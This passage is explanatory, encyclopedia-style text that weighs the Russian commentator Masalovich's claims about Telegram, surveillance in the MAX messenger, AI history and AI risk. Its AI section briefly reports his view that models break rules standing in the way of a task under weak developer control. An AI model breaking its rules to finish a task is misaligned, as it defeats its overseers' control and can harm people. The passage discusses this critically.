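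In the same interview, Masalovich says that Telegram spies for France and the United States and that MAX is the most harmless of the well-known messengers. MAX is a Russian app that the authorities promote as a replacement for Telegram and WhatsApp. In 2024, after French police arrested its founder, Telegram said it would give some user data to authorities that made valid legal requests, which is very different from spying for a government.

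There is evidence against the claim about MAX. Oleksandr Haidamashko (2026), in *Ніби ми не знали* ("As if we didn't know"), reports that American researchers found hidden functions in the app that take screenshots, read messages and intercept payments. His report needs some caution because he writes for a Ukrainian outlet, which has a strong motive to portray a Russian state project negatively. Milder evidence comes from CNews, a Russian technology publication, which reported in November 2026 that MAX would connect to a state system to check the SIM cards and phone numbers behind its accounts. The stated purpose is security, but the connection would also tie accounts more closely to numbers that the state can check.

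Whether MAX is harmless therefore depends on whom the user fears. A Russian official who worries about foreign intelligence might reasonably prefer it to Telegram. For someone who worries about the Russian state, it is probably among the worst choices, and Masalovich's claim is wrong. His other views in the interview match those of the broadcaster's usual guests. According to Repin, Masalovich believes the West is losing to Russia on the battlefield and trying to make up for it online.

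### Artificial intelligence

Masalovich has followed neural networks for much longer than most commentators. He told Ekaterina Gvozdovskaya (2026) in an interview for the regional newspaper *Amurskaya Pravda* that he worked with Alexander Galushkin, a pioneer of neural-network theory in the Soviet Union, and that in 1990 Galushkin advised him to drop everything because AI was about to take over the world. Masalovich says he believed this and wrote about 200 articles, while other people thought he was mad. This may help explain why he now doubts such predictions.

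Masalovich describes the present boom as the fourth "coming" of AI. He says the first followed a 1950s program that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English, and his account of it is broadly right. He dates the third to the early 2000s and includes in it the adversarial and diffusion methods for generating images, but researchers introduced those methods in 2014 and 2015, more than a decade later.

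In September 2026, Masalovich told the Russian weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* that AI on its present algorithmic basis will not threaten to destroy humanity for at least ten years. Nobody can test this forecast before 2036, and even then he could defend a failed forecast by saying it covered only AI on its "present algorithmic basis", since the algorithms will certainly have changed.

Grigory Stankevich (2026), writing on the news site 7 Дней ("7 Days"), paraphrases Masalovich as saying that AI has no will of its own and works within limits set by its developers. But Masalovich also says that models can break rules that stand in the way of a task, and he blames weak control by the companies that make them. These statements do not fit together well. A system that breaks its rules to finish a task could do great harm without having a will of its own, and weak control by developers is a large part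 of what worries people who take the dangers of AI seriously.

On the same day, RT summarised his remarks to another Russian broadcaster, OTR. He saw no point in slowing AI down and wanted stricter control of developers and their products. He also suggested that companies may talk up the dangers because they have to justify their spending to investors. That may be true of some companies, but their warnings could still be correct. Masalovich has his own interest in the matter because he works in the Russian technology business. In the same remarks, he warned about sending data to foreign AI services and thought that losing access to them might help Russian technology.

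In the interview with Gvozdovskaya, Masalovich says that chatbots calculate which words are likely to follow one another and have no mechanism for thinking as humans do. He gives the example of a left-handed person who has bought a mug with the handle on the right. Any human would turn the mug round, he says, but the chatbot suggests returning it or gluing on a new handle. When a model fails such a question, a worker writes the correct answer and trains the system until it answers correctly. According to Masalovich, hundreds of thousands of people do this work, and what looks like intelligence is often the result of it.

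This is partly true. AI companies pay large numbers of people to write and grade answers, and a model may well stop failing a famous puzzle because somebody corrected it. But models also learn from tasks that a computer can mark without human help, such as writing programs, which either run or fail. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so no worker could have supplied those answers.
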